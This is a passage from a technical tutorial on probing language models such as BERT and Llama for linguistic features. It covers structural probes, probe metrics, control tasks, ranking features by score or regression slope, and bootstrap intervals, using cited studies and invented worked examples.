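Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the sentence's tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is three links beyond "chef". Suppose a model with three units produced the invented vectors (0, 0, 5) for "was", (1, 0, −2) for "chef" and (1, 1.73, 4) for "store". Suppose also that B keeps the first two units and drops the third, which holds information unrelated to syntax.

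| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| was, chef | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 39 | 3 |
| was, store | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Before the transformation, "was" is closest to "store", its neighbour in the sentence, but afterwards it is closest to "chef", its subject. Squared distances suit trees because they can add up along a path, as the number of links does. Here, the step from "was" to "chef" is at a right angle to the step from "chef" to "store", so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two steps add up to the squared distance from "was" to "store".

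Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, B, to make ‖Bh‖² match a word's depth. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent one.

The rebuilt tree connects all the words of a sentence using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. With layer 15 of BERT-large, 82.5% of these links were correct, versus 48.9% when each word was linked to the next. A stronger baseline, which passed static word vectors through a network layer with random weights, reached 59.8%. The depth probe found the root of the sentence 89.4% of the time at layer 15, compared with 64.4% for that baseline.

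A version of B that reduced each vector to 64 or 128 numbers rebuilt trees as well as the full one, so the information the probe uses fits into a small part of the representation. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately, but they wanted to test the narrower claim that the geometry of the vectors matches the tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later found with their nonsense sentences that some of the probe's success depends on word meaning.

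### Which score to report

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a suitable measure when categories are similar in size. When they are not, accuracy can be high even if a probe gets every example of a rare category wrong. In the Chinese data that Li and Subramani used to test probes for inflection (the grammatical form of a word), 3,947 of 6,324 words were singular and only 3 were plural. Linear probes on the middle and later layers of one small Chinese model were about 94% accurate but never classified a plural correctly.

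Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with every category weighted equally. A category's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that category that are correct and R is the share of the category's examples that the probe finds.

Accuracy and macro-F1 should each be compared with the majority-class score, which comes from always guessing the most common label. For inflection, this baseline is 36% accuracy in Li and Subramani's English data and 62% in their Chinese test data, so 95% accuracy is a larger improvement in English. Always guessing "singular" in English gives a macro-F1 of only 0.07, because the other seven categories each have an F1 of zero.

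Held-out R² suits a continuous feature when the size of the errors matters. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of about zero, so the metric has a built-in baseline comparable to the majority-class score in classification. Spearman correlation works when only the order matters. If a probe predicts 10, 20 and 30 for words at depths 1, 2 and 3, its Spearman correlation is 1 but its R² is far below zero.

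Hewitt and Manning report Spearman correlations for both of their probes, averaged first among sentences of the same length and then across lengths from 5 to 50 words. Pooling all the words would have raised a probe's score for telling long sentences from short ones, since long sentences usually have deeper trees.

### Inflection and lexemes in 25 models

Most of the methods above were developed on BERT and other models of its time. Li and Subramani applied them to 25 models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They probed each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to, such as "walk" for "walked".

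The labels came from Universal Dependencies treebanks. The English data has 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 8 inflection categories and 7,848 lexemes. When a word was split into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the activation at the last one. At each layer they trained a ridge regression with λ = 0.01 and a neural network with 64 hidden units. With tens of thousands of examples, a λ this small has almost no effect on activation dimensions of ordinary variance, so the scale of the activations should matter little to their linear probes.

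The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes on English, in per cent.

| Model | Inflection: first layer | Middle | Last | Lexeme: first layer | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 94.2 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 77.2 |
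| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection is easy to predict at every depth, whereas lexemes become harder to predict in later layers, especially in BERT and DeBERTa. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical information but retain less of the word's identity as they add context. They also acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because choosing among thousands of lexemes is much harder than choosing among eight inflections. Rare inflections caused many of the errors. Averaged over BERT Base's layers, accuracy was 97.1% for singular nouns but 75.9% for superlatives.

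The same word forms could occur in training and test data, so Li and Subramani also report selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels fixed for each word form. For inflection in Llama 3.1, selectivity rose from 4 points in the first layer to 48 in the middle. Real accuracy rose by only 6 points over the same layers. The rest of the increase came from a fall in accuracy on the random labels, from 87% to 49%, because individual words are harder to recognise from the later vectors.

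Selectivity for lexemes was mostly between 10 and 18 points in English after the first layer, and about zero in Chinese. Li and Subramani take low selectivity as evidence that high lexeme accuracy comes mainly from surface correlations. But the Chinese result follows from the task, because the Chinese data has 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so predicting the lexeme amounts to recognising the form, which is also what the control task requires.

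The nonlinear probes were usually slightly more accurate but less selective. In the middle layer of BERT Base, their selectivity for inflection was 42 points, compared with 56 for the linear probes. Some of the nonlinear probes' low scores probably reflect failed training. With 64 hidden values, a nonlinear probe can reproduce any linear probe with eight categories, but on the first layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B it reached only 66.6% accuracy for inflection, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe.

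Extreme activations also persist in newer models. They reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. A single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the Qwen model's middle layer, yet the linear probe predicted inflection with 95.9% accuracy.

Li and Subramani also probed two models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, at several checkpoints during training. Probe accuracy for inflection was high from the earliest checkpoints they tested, while accuracy for lexemes tended to fall as training continued. In a final experiment, they added a vector to a word's representation to change its inflection, for example from past tense to the "-ing" form. In most models this changed the linear probe's prediction at least 98% of the time. They measured only the effect on the probe, so the experiment does not show whether the model's output would have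 changed.

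## Ranking linguistic features by how well a probe predicts them

A common way to rank linguistic features is to train a separate probe for each one on the same vectors and sort the features by their held-out scores. For continuous features, the score is usually R² or the correlation between predicted and true values. The sentences, data split and type of probe should be the same for every feature, because differences in these could also change the scores. A high rank means a feature is easy to predict from the vectors. Ranking by regression slope can give a different order, because a slope measures how much one variable changes with the other.

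### 68 sentence features in BERT

In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) applied this method to 68 features of English sentences, such as tree depth, the share of words that are pronouns, and the average number of dependents per verb. They calculated the features from the annotations of 23,943 sentences in three Universal Dependencies treebanks. They represented each sentence by BERT's vector for the marker that the tokeniser puts at the start, which can attend to the whole sentence.

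Their probe was a linear support vector regression. Like ridge regression, it predicts w·h + b, but training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, |zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b| − ε)

Errors smaller than ε add nothing to the loss. Above ε, the loss grows linearly with the error rather than quadratically, so a few unusual sentences have less influence on the weights. The constant C sets how much the errors count relative to the penalty on the weights. Miaschi and colleagues evaluated the probe with five-fold cross-validation and scored it by the Spearman correlation between predicted and true values.

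Most of the features change with sentence length, so they also calculated the Spearman correlation between each feature and length alone. The table gives the averages for nine groups of features over BERT's twelve layers.

| Group | Probe | Length alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness (share of distinct words) | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Tree structure (depth, length of links) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
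| Verb inflection | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Order of subject, verb and object | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Subordinate clauses | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Types of syntactic relation | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Raw text (sentence length, word length) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Verb structure (such as dependents per verb) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

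Tree structure and vocabulary richness tie for first when features are ranked by probe score. When features are ranked by the difference between the probe score and the score from length alone, vocabulary richness stays first, parts of speech rise from near the bottom to second, and tree structure falls to last.

Subtracting one correlation from another is a crude adjustment, because a feature that length already predicts well has little room to improve. A partial correlation measures how closely the predictions follow the feature after removing what length explains of both:

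(r_zp − r_zL · r_pL) / √((1 − r_zL²)(1 − r_pL²))

A feature with the tree-structure group's average correlations would correlate at 0.78 with the probe's predictions and 0.70 with sentence length. Its partial correlation with the predictions, controlling for length, would be at least 0.48, however closely the predictions followed length. The probe may therefore have learned a good deal about trees besides length, even though the two correlations differ by only 0.08. Another way to control for length is to calculate correlations separately among sentences of the same length, as Hewitt and Manning did for their structural probe.

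The group averages also hide large differences between features. The raw-text group contains only sentence length and word length. Sentence length correlates perfectly with itself, so a group average of 0.52 means that sentence length and word length have a correlation of about 0.04. The probe can score at most 1 on sentence length, so a group average of 0.68 means that it scores at least 0.36 on word length. The gain for word length is therefore at least 0.32, twice the average gain for the group.

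Miaschi and colleagues report similar contrasts in other feature groups. The probes were better at predicting how often a sentence used relations involving determiners, prepositions and conjunctions than how often adjectives modified nouns. The probes also did worse on narrow classes such as past participles than on verbs as a whole. When the researchers clustered the features by their scores at each layer, the clusters combined features from different groups among the nine. One cluster contained sentence length, tree depth, and the shares of determiners and pronouns.

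### The same features with other vectors

The ranking depends on how the researcher represents a sentence. Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2020), in *Contextual and Non-Contextual Word Embeddings*, used the same 68 features and type of probe on BERT and on Word2Vec's static vectors. When they summed the Word2Vec vectors of a sentence, the probe's scores averaged 0.61 for syntactic features and 0.59 for features based on parts of speech and inflection. When they took the mean of the vectors instead, the order reversed, with syntactic features at 0.54 and the other group at 0.61. A sum tends to grow with the number of words, which probably helps the probe predict features that depend on length, such as tree depth.

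Averaged over four ways of combining the word vectors, Word2Vec scored 0.56 across all features and BERT scored 0.53, but which model did better depended on the kind of feature. BERT was generally better on the features most closely tied to syntax, and Word2Vec on the distribution of parts of speech.

The two studies also report different scores for the vector at BERT's start marker. Miaschi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.69 over all layers, while Miaschi and Dell'Orletta report 0.51 at the fifth layer and 0.48 at the last. The second study used a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, but that seems too small a change to explain the gap. Unreported differences in scaling or in the probe's settings may be the cause. Scores from separate studies therefore shouldn't be combined in one ranking, even when the features and sentences are the same.

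Fine-tuning the model also changes the ranking. Miaschi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell whether the writer of an English sentence was a native speaker of Italian or of another language. Training on Italian and Spanish writers lowered the correlation at the last layer by 0.17 for third-person singular present verbs and by 0.06 for tree depth.

### Word ratings in ten models

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed 58 features of English words. Some are counts from text corpora, such as word frequency. The others come from experiments with people, including ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is and the time people take to recognise it. The study covers five BERT-type models with 304 to 570 million parameters and five GPT-type models with 14 to 32 billion.

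Tikhomirova and Wulff trained ridge regressions for each feature and layer on random samples of 4,000 words, using five-fold cross-validation. They drew ten samples and averaged the 50 resulting R² values. They then repeated the procedure with the feature's values shuffled among the words, and subtracted the shuffled R² from the real one to get what they call selectivity. However, no word was in both the training and the test data, so the shuffled task, unlike a control task, cannot detect memorised words.

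Subtracting the R² on shuffled labels can also raise a score. That R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, because a probe that fits chance patterns predicts new words less accurately than guessing the mean would. An R² of 0.40 on the real labels could therefore become anything from 0.41 to 0.98. This should have little effect on the order of features within one layer, where the shuffled scores are probably similar for all features. It affects comparisons between layers more, because the increase is largest where the probe overfits most.

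For BERT-type models, the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer for 29.7% of the combinations of feature and model by plain R², but for only 7.4% after the subtraction. For GPT-type models, the share was below 1% either way, so the evidence that late layers are a poor choice is much stronger for those models. After the subtraction, no feature in any model scored best at the final layer.

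Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word's vector in three ways, and the choice affected how well probes predicted every feature. They used the word on its own, the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and an average over 50 sentences from web text. Adding context raised the median plain R² by 0.106 over the word on its own, and averaging over 50 sentences gave the best scores. With context, the probes kept 80% to 90% of their best score over much of the network, so the exact position of the best layer means little.

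Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also ranked the features by typical depth, using

Σ λ(ℓ)·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where λ(ℓ) is the layer's relative position in the network and Δ(ℓ) is its score minus the score of the worst layer. Subtracting the worst score reduces the weakness in the average that Ács and colleagues used. In the earlier example of steadily rising accuracy, it moves the average from layer 6.5 to layer 8.3.

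Word frequency came early in this order, and pleasantness and concreteness came later. The Spearman correlation between two models' orders was above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs of models of the same type.

Many of the 58 features measure nearly the same thing. Ten are word frequencies from different corpora, and another five count how many documents contain the word. If all fifteen ranked near the top, that would be roughly one finding. Features such as the age at which people learn a word also correlate with frequency, so a probe can predict them partly by predicting frequency. Tikhomirova and Wulff say their analysis does not fully separate such features.

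### Sentence complexity in seven languages

Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, probed Glot500-m, a BERT-type model that covers 511 languages, for six continuous features of questions in Arabic, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Russian. They averaged the token vectors of each question and trained nonlinear probes at all twelve layers. They report the mean squared error, which is a poor basis for ranking because features with little variance have small errors even when the probe has learned nothing.

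They also give the error from always predicting the mean, which is approximately the feature's variance, so one minus the ratio of the probe's error to this error is approximately R². The table lists this value for the best layer in Russian.

| Feature | Error from predicting the mean | Probe's error | Approximate R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| Lexical density (share of content words) | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.48 |
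| Tree depth | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.36 |
| Distance between linked words | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.24 |
| Length of subordinate chains | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| Dependents per verb | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.07 |

By squared error, lexical density is only fourth, behind tree depth and the distance between linked words. By R², it is second.

The order also varies between languages. In Japanese, the best probe for lexical density had an error of 0.071, higher than the 0.063 error from predicting the mean. For subordinate chains, the approximate R² was 0.42 in Japanese but 0.09 in Russian.

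Kokot and Poelman's summary of results gives each feature's score in a single language, and the language differs between features, so it doesn't rank the features for any one language. The summary also lists an error of 0.002 for a tree-depth probe on Glot500-m. This is probably a misprint, because the lowest error for any such probe in their detailed results is 0.016.

### Why the scores are not directly comparable

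Dividing by the variance removes differences of scale between features, but other differences remain, such as label noise. In an invented example, a probe's predictions correlate at 0.80 with the true values of feature A and at 0.75 with those of feature B. A parser labels A and makes mistakes, while the labels for B are perfect.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true values | 0.80 | 0.75 |
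| Variance of the true values | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of the labelling errors | 2.25 | 0 |
| Correlation with the labels | 0.64 | 0.75 |

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and the predictions, the labels for A have a variance of 6.25. The correlation is then multiplied by √(4/6.25) = 0.8, which lowers it from 0.80 to 0.64 and puts A below B. Even a perfect probe could not have a correlation above 0.80 with these labels.

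Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the labels' reliability corrects for label noise. For A, the reliability is 4/6.25 = 0.64, and the correction recovers the correlation of 0.80. Researchers can estimate reliability by correlating the labels of two independent annotators. The correction fails if the probe has learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes. In Kokot and Poelman's data, noise probably lowers the correlation for tree depth more than for the number of tokens, because a parser can count tokens almost perfectly but has to link the words correctly to get the depth right.

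Restricting the range of a feature lowers its R² even if the probe's errors stay the same size. If the errors have a variance of 1 and tree depth has a variance of 4, R² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In a sample where tree depth has a variance of 1.5, the same errors would give an R² of 0.33. In Kokot and Poelman's data, the average distance between linked words has a variance of about 0.108 in Japanese and 0.009 in English. A mean squared error of 0.009 would therefore give an R² of 0.92 in Japanese and zero in English.

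When a feature is skewed, a few very large values can dominate R², which is one reason to use the logarithm of word frequency, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do. Spearman correlation avoids this, but its maximum can be well below 1 for features with many identical values. Suppose a feature is 1 in a share q of sentences and 0 in the rest, and the probe gives every sentence a different prediction. Even if the probe ranks every 1 above every 0, the Spearman correlation cannot exceed √(3q(1 − q)). This limit is 0.87 when half of the sentences have the feature and 0.52 when a tenth do. It may have lowered some of the scores in Miaschi and colleagues' ranking, since features such as the share of verbs with four dependents are probably zero in most sentences.

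Ranking categorical features by raw accuracy tends to favor those with fewer classes, because guessing is right more often. With equally common classes, guessing is right 50% of the time for two classes and 12.5% for eight. A probe with 85% accuracy on two classes therefore closes 70% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, while one with 80% accuracy on eight classes closes 77%. Measuring accuracy this way doesn't make the tasks equally hard, because some classes are harder to tell apart than others.

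Features differ in how closely they follow sentence length. In *Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks*, Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2023) trained probes on real feature values and on deliberately distorted ones. The probes generally predicted the real values better, but sentence length strongly affected the results and could confound the predictions. Comparing each feature's score with an input-only baseline helps, because the probe and the baseline are scored against the same labels, with the same noise, range and skew.

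### A bootstrap interval for a rank

A different sample of test sentences would give slightly different scores, and features with similar scores could change places. The bootstrap estimates how easily this could happen by resampling the test sentences:

1. Save every probe's predictions for the n test sentences.
2. Draw n sentences at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
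3. Recalculate the score of every feature on this same draw, and rank the features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and record each feature's rank each time.

A feature's interval is the middle 95% of its recorded ranks. Using the same draw for all features matters because some sentences are hard for several probes at once, and this shared difficulty partly cancels out when the features are compared. The researcher should draw whole sentences if the examples are words and several come from the same sentence, or word types if the ratings depend only on the word type.

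The following invented example has five features and 500 test sentences. The score intervals approximate the standard error of a correlation r as (1 − r²)/√n, and the rank intervals assume that the errors in the five scores are independent.

| Feature | Correlation | 95% interval for the score | 95% interval for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 1 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 2 to 4 |
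| C | 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.76 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 2 to 4 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 5 |

The data support ranking A first and E last, but not any order among B, C and D. C would score higher than B in about a quarter of samples of 500 sentences, so another researcher with a different sample could easily report the opposite order. Listing the three as tied for second is more accurate.

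The score intervals of A and B overlap slightly, although A ranks first in nearly every draw. For close pairs like this, the researcher should calculate the difference between the two scores in each draw. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the data support ranking one feature above the other. With dozens of features there are hundreds or thousands of pairs, and some will pass this test by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold, such as the middle 99.9%.

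A larger test set allows a finer ranking. Kokot and Poelman had at most about 200 test sentences for each language. With 200 sentences, a correlation of 0.60 has a confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.69, so their results can rank features only where the differences are large. With the 23,943 sentences in Miaschi and colleagues' study, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.61.

The bootstrap described here measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. Retraining the probes on resampled training sentences would also include the uncertainty from training, but would take much more computation. Neither method covers the researcher's choices, such as how to combine the word vectors. In Miaschi and Dell'Orletta's experiment, summing the vectors instead of averaging them raised the average score for syntax by 0.07, several times the width of the interval that 23,943 sentences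 would give. With a large dataset, it is therefore more informative to repeat the ranking with another way of combining the vectors than to collect more sentences.

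## Ranking linguistic features by regression slope

Researchers can rank features by regression slope instead of probe score, but they have to say which slope they mean, because probing involves three slopes that can produce different rankings of the same features. Scale, correlations between features, labelling errors and penalties also affect the ranking.

### Three different slopes

In the earlier invented example of five sentences, the slope for predicting activation from tree depth (the encoding slope) was 0.19, and the slope for predicting depth from activation (the decoding slope) was 4.75.

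When a probe has many units, its weights are the decoding slopes. With one unit, the product of the encoding and decoding slopes is R², not 1, so the slopes are not inverses of each other, although the names suggest that encoding and decoding are, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. If two features have the same R² and the same scale, the one that changes the activation less has the larger weight, because the probe has to scale up a smaller change. Researchers use weights to rank the units within one probe, but a large weight does not mean that the model represents a feature strongly.

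The third slope comes from plotting the probe's predictions against the true values and fitting a line. For the five sentences, with true depths of 5 to 9, the predictions are 5.575, 6.05, 6.525, 7.475 and 9.375. The fitted line has a slope of 0.90, so the predictions vary slightly less than the true depths.

This slope is the same number as R², and for ordinary least squares on its own training data it always is. The errors e = z − ẑ of such a regression have no correlation with its predictions ẑ, because otherwise different weights would have produced smaller errors. The covariance of ẑ with z = ẑ + e is therefore just the variance of ẑ, and

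slope of ẑ on z = cov(ẑ, z) / var(z) = var(ẑ) / var(z) = R²

Ranking features by this slope gives the same order as ranking them by training R², so it adds nothing.

The equality need not hold when the probe is fitted with a penalty or tested on new data. In the five-sentence example, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.4 halves the decoding slope and so halves each prediction's distance from the mean. The slope of predicted on true values drops to 0.45 and R² to 0.68, while the correlation stays at 0.95. On held-out data, the slope can be exactly 1 while R² is −2. This happens when the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true depths and have the same mean but twice the standard deviation. The slope can show whether predictions are spread too narrowly or too widely, but it is a poor basis for ranking features.

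### The effect of scale

With one predictor, every regression slope follows from the correlation r and the two standard deviations:

slope = r × (SD of the outcome / SD of the predictor)

In the following invented example, a unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Sentence length | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 8 words | 1.5 levels |
| Correlation with activation | 0.60 | 0.55 |
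| Encoding slope | 0.60 × 1/8 = 0.075 per word | 0.55 × 1/1.5 = 0.367 per level |
| Decoding slope | 0.60 × 8/1 = 4.8 words | 0.55 × 1.5/1 = 0.825 levels |

Depth has the larger encoding slope, by a factor of almost five, and length has the larger decoding slope, by a factor of almost six. Both rankings result from the units of measurement. One extra word is an eighth of a standard deviation in length, whereas one extra level is two-thirds of a standard deviation in depth. If the researcher measured length in tens of words, its encoding slope would be 0.75, which is larger than the slope for depth.

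Standardising all the variables removes this problem. Each slope then equals the correlation, in both directions, and length leads narrowly with 0.60 to 0.55.

But a standardised slope depends on how much the feature varies in the sample. Suppose another researcher chooses sentences whose lengths have a standard deviation of 4 words, and the activation still rises by 0.075 per word with the same scatter around the line. The standardised slope drops from 0.60 to 0.35. Standardised slopes are therefore better for comparing features within one dataset, and raw slopes are better for comparing the same feature across datasets.

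### Length and depth in one regression

Long sentences usually have deep trees, so a unit whose activation depends only on length will also correlate with depth. The researcher separates the two by putting both features into one encoding regression. Each slope then shows how the activation changes with one feature while the other stays constant.

Suppose that length and depth have a correlation of 0.80. With two standardised predictors, the slopes are

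length: (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44

depth: (0.55 − 0.80 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.07 / 0.36 = 0.19

If the unit followed only length, depth would still have a correlation of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 with the activation. The actual correlation is 0.55, which is 0.07 higher. Length explains 64% of the variance in depth, leaving only 36% for measuring depth's own effect. Dividing 0.07 by 0.36 gives that effect per full standard deviation of depth.

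The R² of the joint regression is the sum of each slope times the matching correlation, 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.55, which is 0.374 with unrounded slopes. Length alone has an R² of 0.60² = 0.360, so adding depth raises R² by only about 0.014. Depth alone has an R² of 0.55² = 0.3025, so adding length raises R² by about 0.071, roughly five times as much, even though the two features have similar R² when tested separately.

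If depth's correlation with the activation were 0.45, below the 0.48 expected from length alone, its joint slope would be (0.45 − 0.48)/0.36 = −0.08. Depth would still correlate positively with the activation overall, but among sentences of the same length, deeper ones would have slightly lower activations. Reporting "a negative effect of depth" would be misleading without stating that length is held fixed.

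Correlated features also make the slopes less certain. A correlation of 0.80 between two predictors multiplies the standard error of each slope by 1/√0.36, or 1.67, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many sentences to get the same precision. With 500 sentences, the 95% interval for the slope of 0.19 would run from about 0.08 to 0.31. The interval for the slope of −0.08 would run from about −0.20 to 0.03, so its negative sign could easily be due to chance. A bootstrap over sentences shows how often two features swap ranks, as it does for ranks based on scores.

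*Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), which predicts brain activity from features of speech, uses variance partitioning to measure how much correlated features explain in common. A feature set's unique R² is the R² of the joint regression minus the R² of the other set alone. The shared R² is the sum of the two sets' individual R² values minus the joint R². In the example, length's unique R² is 0.071, depth's is 0.014 and the shared R² is 0.289. More than three-quarters of the explained variance could therefore be due to either feature, and no calculation on these data can divide it between them. To divide it, the researcher would need sentences in which length and depth vary separately.

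The shared part can be negative. If depth had a correlation of only 0.20 with the activation, length and depth together would explain 0.58 of the variance, more than the sum of the 0.36 and 0.04 they explain separately. Depth would then help mainly by cancelling the variation in length that is unrelated to the activation.

### Shuffling a feature or refitting without it

Researchers often rank features by how much the regression's score drops when a feature is removed, instead of by slope. MCML (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, compares the two main ways to remove a feature. Permutation importance keeps the fitted regression and shuffles the feature's values among the examples. The other method refits the regression without the feature.

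Shuffling a feature and refitting without it can give very different results when features correlate. Shuffling depth adds errors because the regression still multiplies the wrong depths by 0.19. Refitting without depth raises the slope for length from 0.44 to 0.60, which makes up for most of the loss. For standardised features in a linear regression, shuffling a feature lowers R² by twice its squared slope on average. Refitting without the feature lowers R² by the squared slope times the share of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain.

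| | Standardised slope | Drop in R² after shuffling | Drop in R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.44 | 0.395 | 0.071 |
| Depth | 0.19 | 0.076 | 0.014 |

The order is the same here, but the sizes differ by a factor of 5.6. Shuffling also creates impossible sentences, such as one with three words and a depth of 12. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, warns that correlations can make feature importance hard to interpret. Conditional permutation is a compromise that shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. In this example it would lower R² by 0.142 for length and 0.027 for depth, twice the drop from refitting.

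### Noisy labels and penalties

Random labelling errors shrink the raw slope when the label is the predictor, as in encoding, but they average out and leave it about the same when the label is the outcome, as in decoding. The errors make some sentences look deeper or shallower than they are, which adds variation to the labels that the activations do not share. The raw encoding slope therefore shrinks in proportion to the labels' reliability, the share of their variance that comes from true differences. With a reliability of 0.80, the raw encoding slope for depth would fall from 0.367 to 0.293. The standardised slope would be multiplied by the square root of the reliability in both encoding and decoding, and would fall from 0.55 to 0.49.

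A joint regression also attributes part of a noisily labeled feature's effect to the features that correlate with it. If the length labels are perfect but the depth labels have a reliability of 0.80, with errors unrelated to length, the slope for depth falls from 0.19 to 0.13, and the slope for length rises from 0.44 to 0.51. The slope for length rises because length predicts part of the true depth that the noisy labels miss.

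A ridge penalty also shrinks slopes, but it tends to make the slopes of correlated features more alike. With 500 sentences and λ = 250, the slopes for length and depth become 0.29 and 0.21. The penalty shrinks the sum of the two slopes by about a fifth and their difference by more than two-thirds. It has more influence on the difference because the data contain far less information about the effect of one feature rising without the other than about the effect of both rising together.

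A penalty can even reverse a slope's sign. In the version of the example where depth has a correlation of 0.45, the same λ changes depth's slope from −0.08 to 0.12. If a researcher chooses λ separately for each feature, some slopes will shrink more than others, and the ranking will partly reflect the penalties. Comparing held-out scores before and after removing a feature is safer, although the penalty still affects those scores.

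### Thousands of units

An encoding regression has a slope for each pair of unit and feature. With 768 units and 68 features, the 52,224 slopes form a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature. Each column gives the change in the whole vector when its feature increases by 1. If the regression contains a single yes/no feature, its column is the average vector of the sentences with the feature minus the average vector of those without it.

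A column's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared slopes, is a better summary than its average because positive and negative slopes cancel out in the average. A feature with slopes of 3 and −4 on two units has a norm of 5 but an average slope of −0.5.

However, a norm is never negative, so chance makes it larger than zero even for an irrelevant feature. With 500 sentences and 768 standardised units, a feature unrelated to the activations would have a typical norm of √(768/500), or about 1.2. The researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the feature's values across sentences, or can replace the norm with the variance explained on held-out data, which is about zero for an irrelevant feature.

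Variance explained also depends on how the researcher combines the units. Suppose one unit has a variance of 10,000 and the other 767 have a variance of 1, and a feature explains 20% of the variance in each ordinary unit but none in the extreme one. The average R² across units is 0.20, but the feature explains only 1.4% of the layer's total variance, because nearly all of that variance comes from the extreme unit. Extreme activations are common in language models, so researchers who report a ranking should state whether they standardised the units.

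### Metric-Learning Encoding Models

Metric-Learning Encoding Models (MLEMs) analyse the units together by predicting the distances between sentences' vectors from the sentences' linguistic differences. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* because regressions on one unit at a time can miss information spread across many units.

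For each pair of sentences i and j, they calculate the distance D between the two vectors. For each feature k, they also record dₖ, which is 1 if the two sentences have different labels and 0 if they have the same label. The simplest version of the method then fits one weight per feature:

D²(i, j) ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ(i, j)

The weight for tense is the predicted increase in squared distance when two sentences differ in tense. A negative weight would mean that a difference brings sentences closer, so the fit allows only weights of zero or more. The fit also includes a ridge penalty, and a fuller version adds weights for pairs of features.

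When the data are balanced, each of these weights is the squared norm of a column of slopes from an encoding regression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing the tense moves the activations of two units by 3 and −4, and changing the subject from singular to plural moves them by 2 and 1. A difference in tense adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the squared distance, and a difference in number adds 2² + 1² = 5. When a pair differs in both, the squared distance is 34 or 26, depending on the directions of the two changes. Balanced data contain both cases equally often, so the average is 30, the sum of 25 and 5. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, similarly describe encoding regressions and analyses of distances as complementary parts of one toolkit.

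Jalouzot and colleagues nevertheless rank features by permutation importance instead of by weight. In a later paper on 43 models, they argue that differences in scale and correlations between features affect raw weights more than permutation importance. Importance also depends on how often a feature varies in the dataset, whereas the weight shows how far apart sentences with different values of the feature are. If half of the sentences are in the past tense, about half of all pairs differ in tense. If only 5% of the sentences are questions, fewer than 10% of pairs differ in this respect. With the same weight, the question feature would account for about a third as much of the variance in squared distances as tense.

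The 2024 paper applies the method to BERT's vector for the start marker in four sets of generated sentences.

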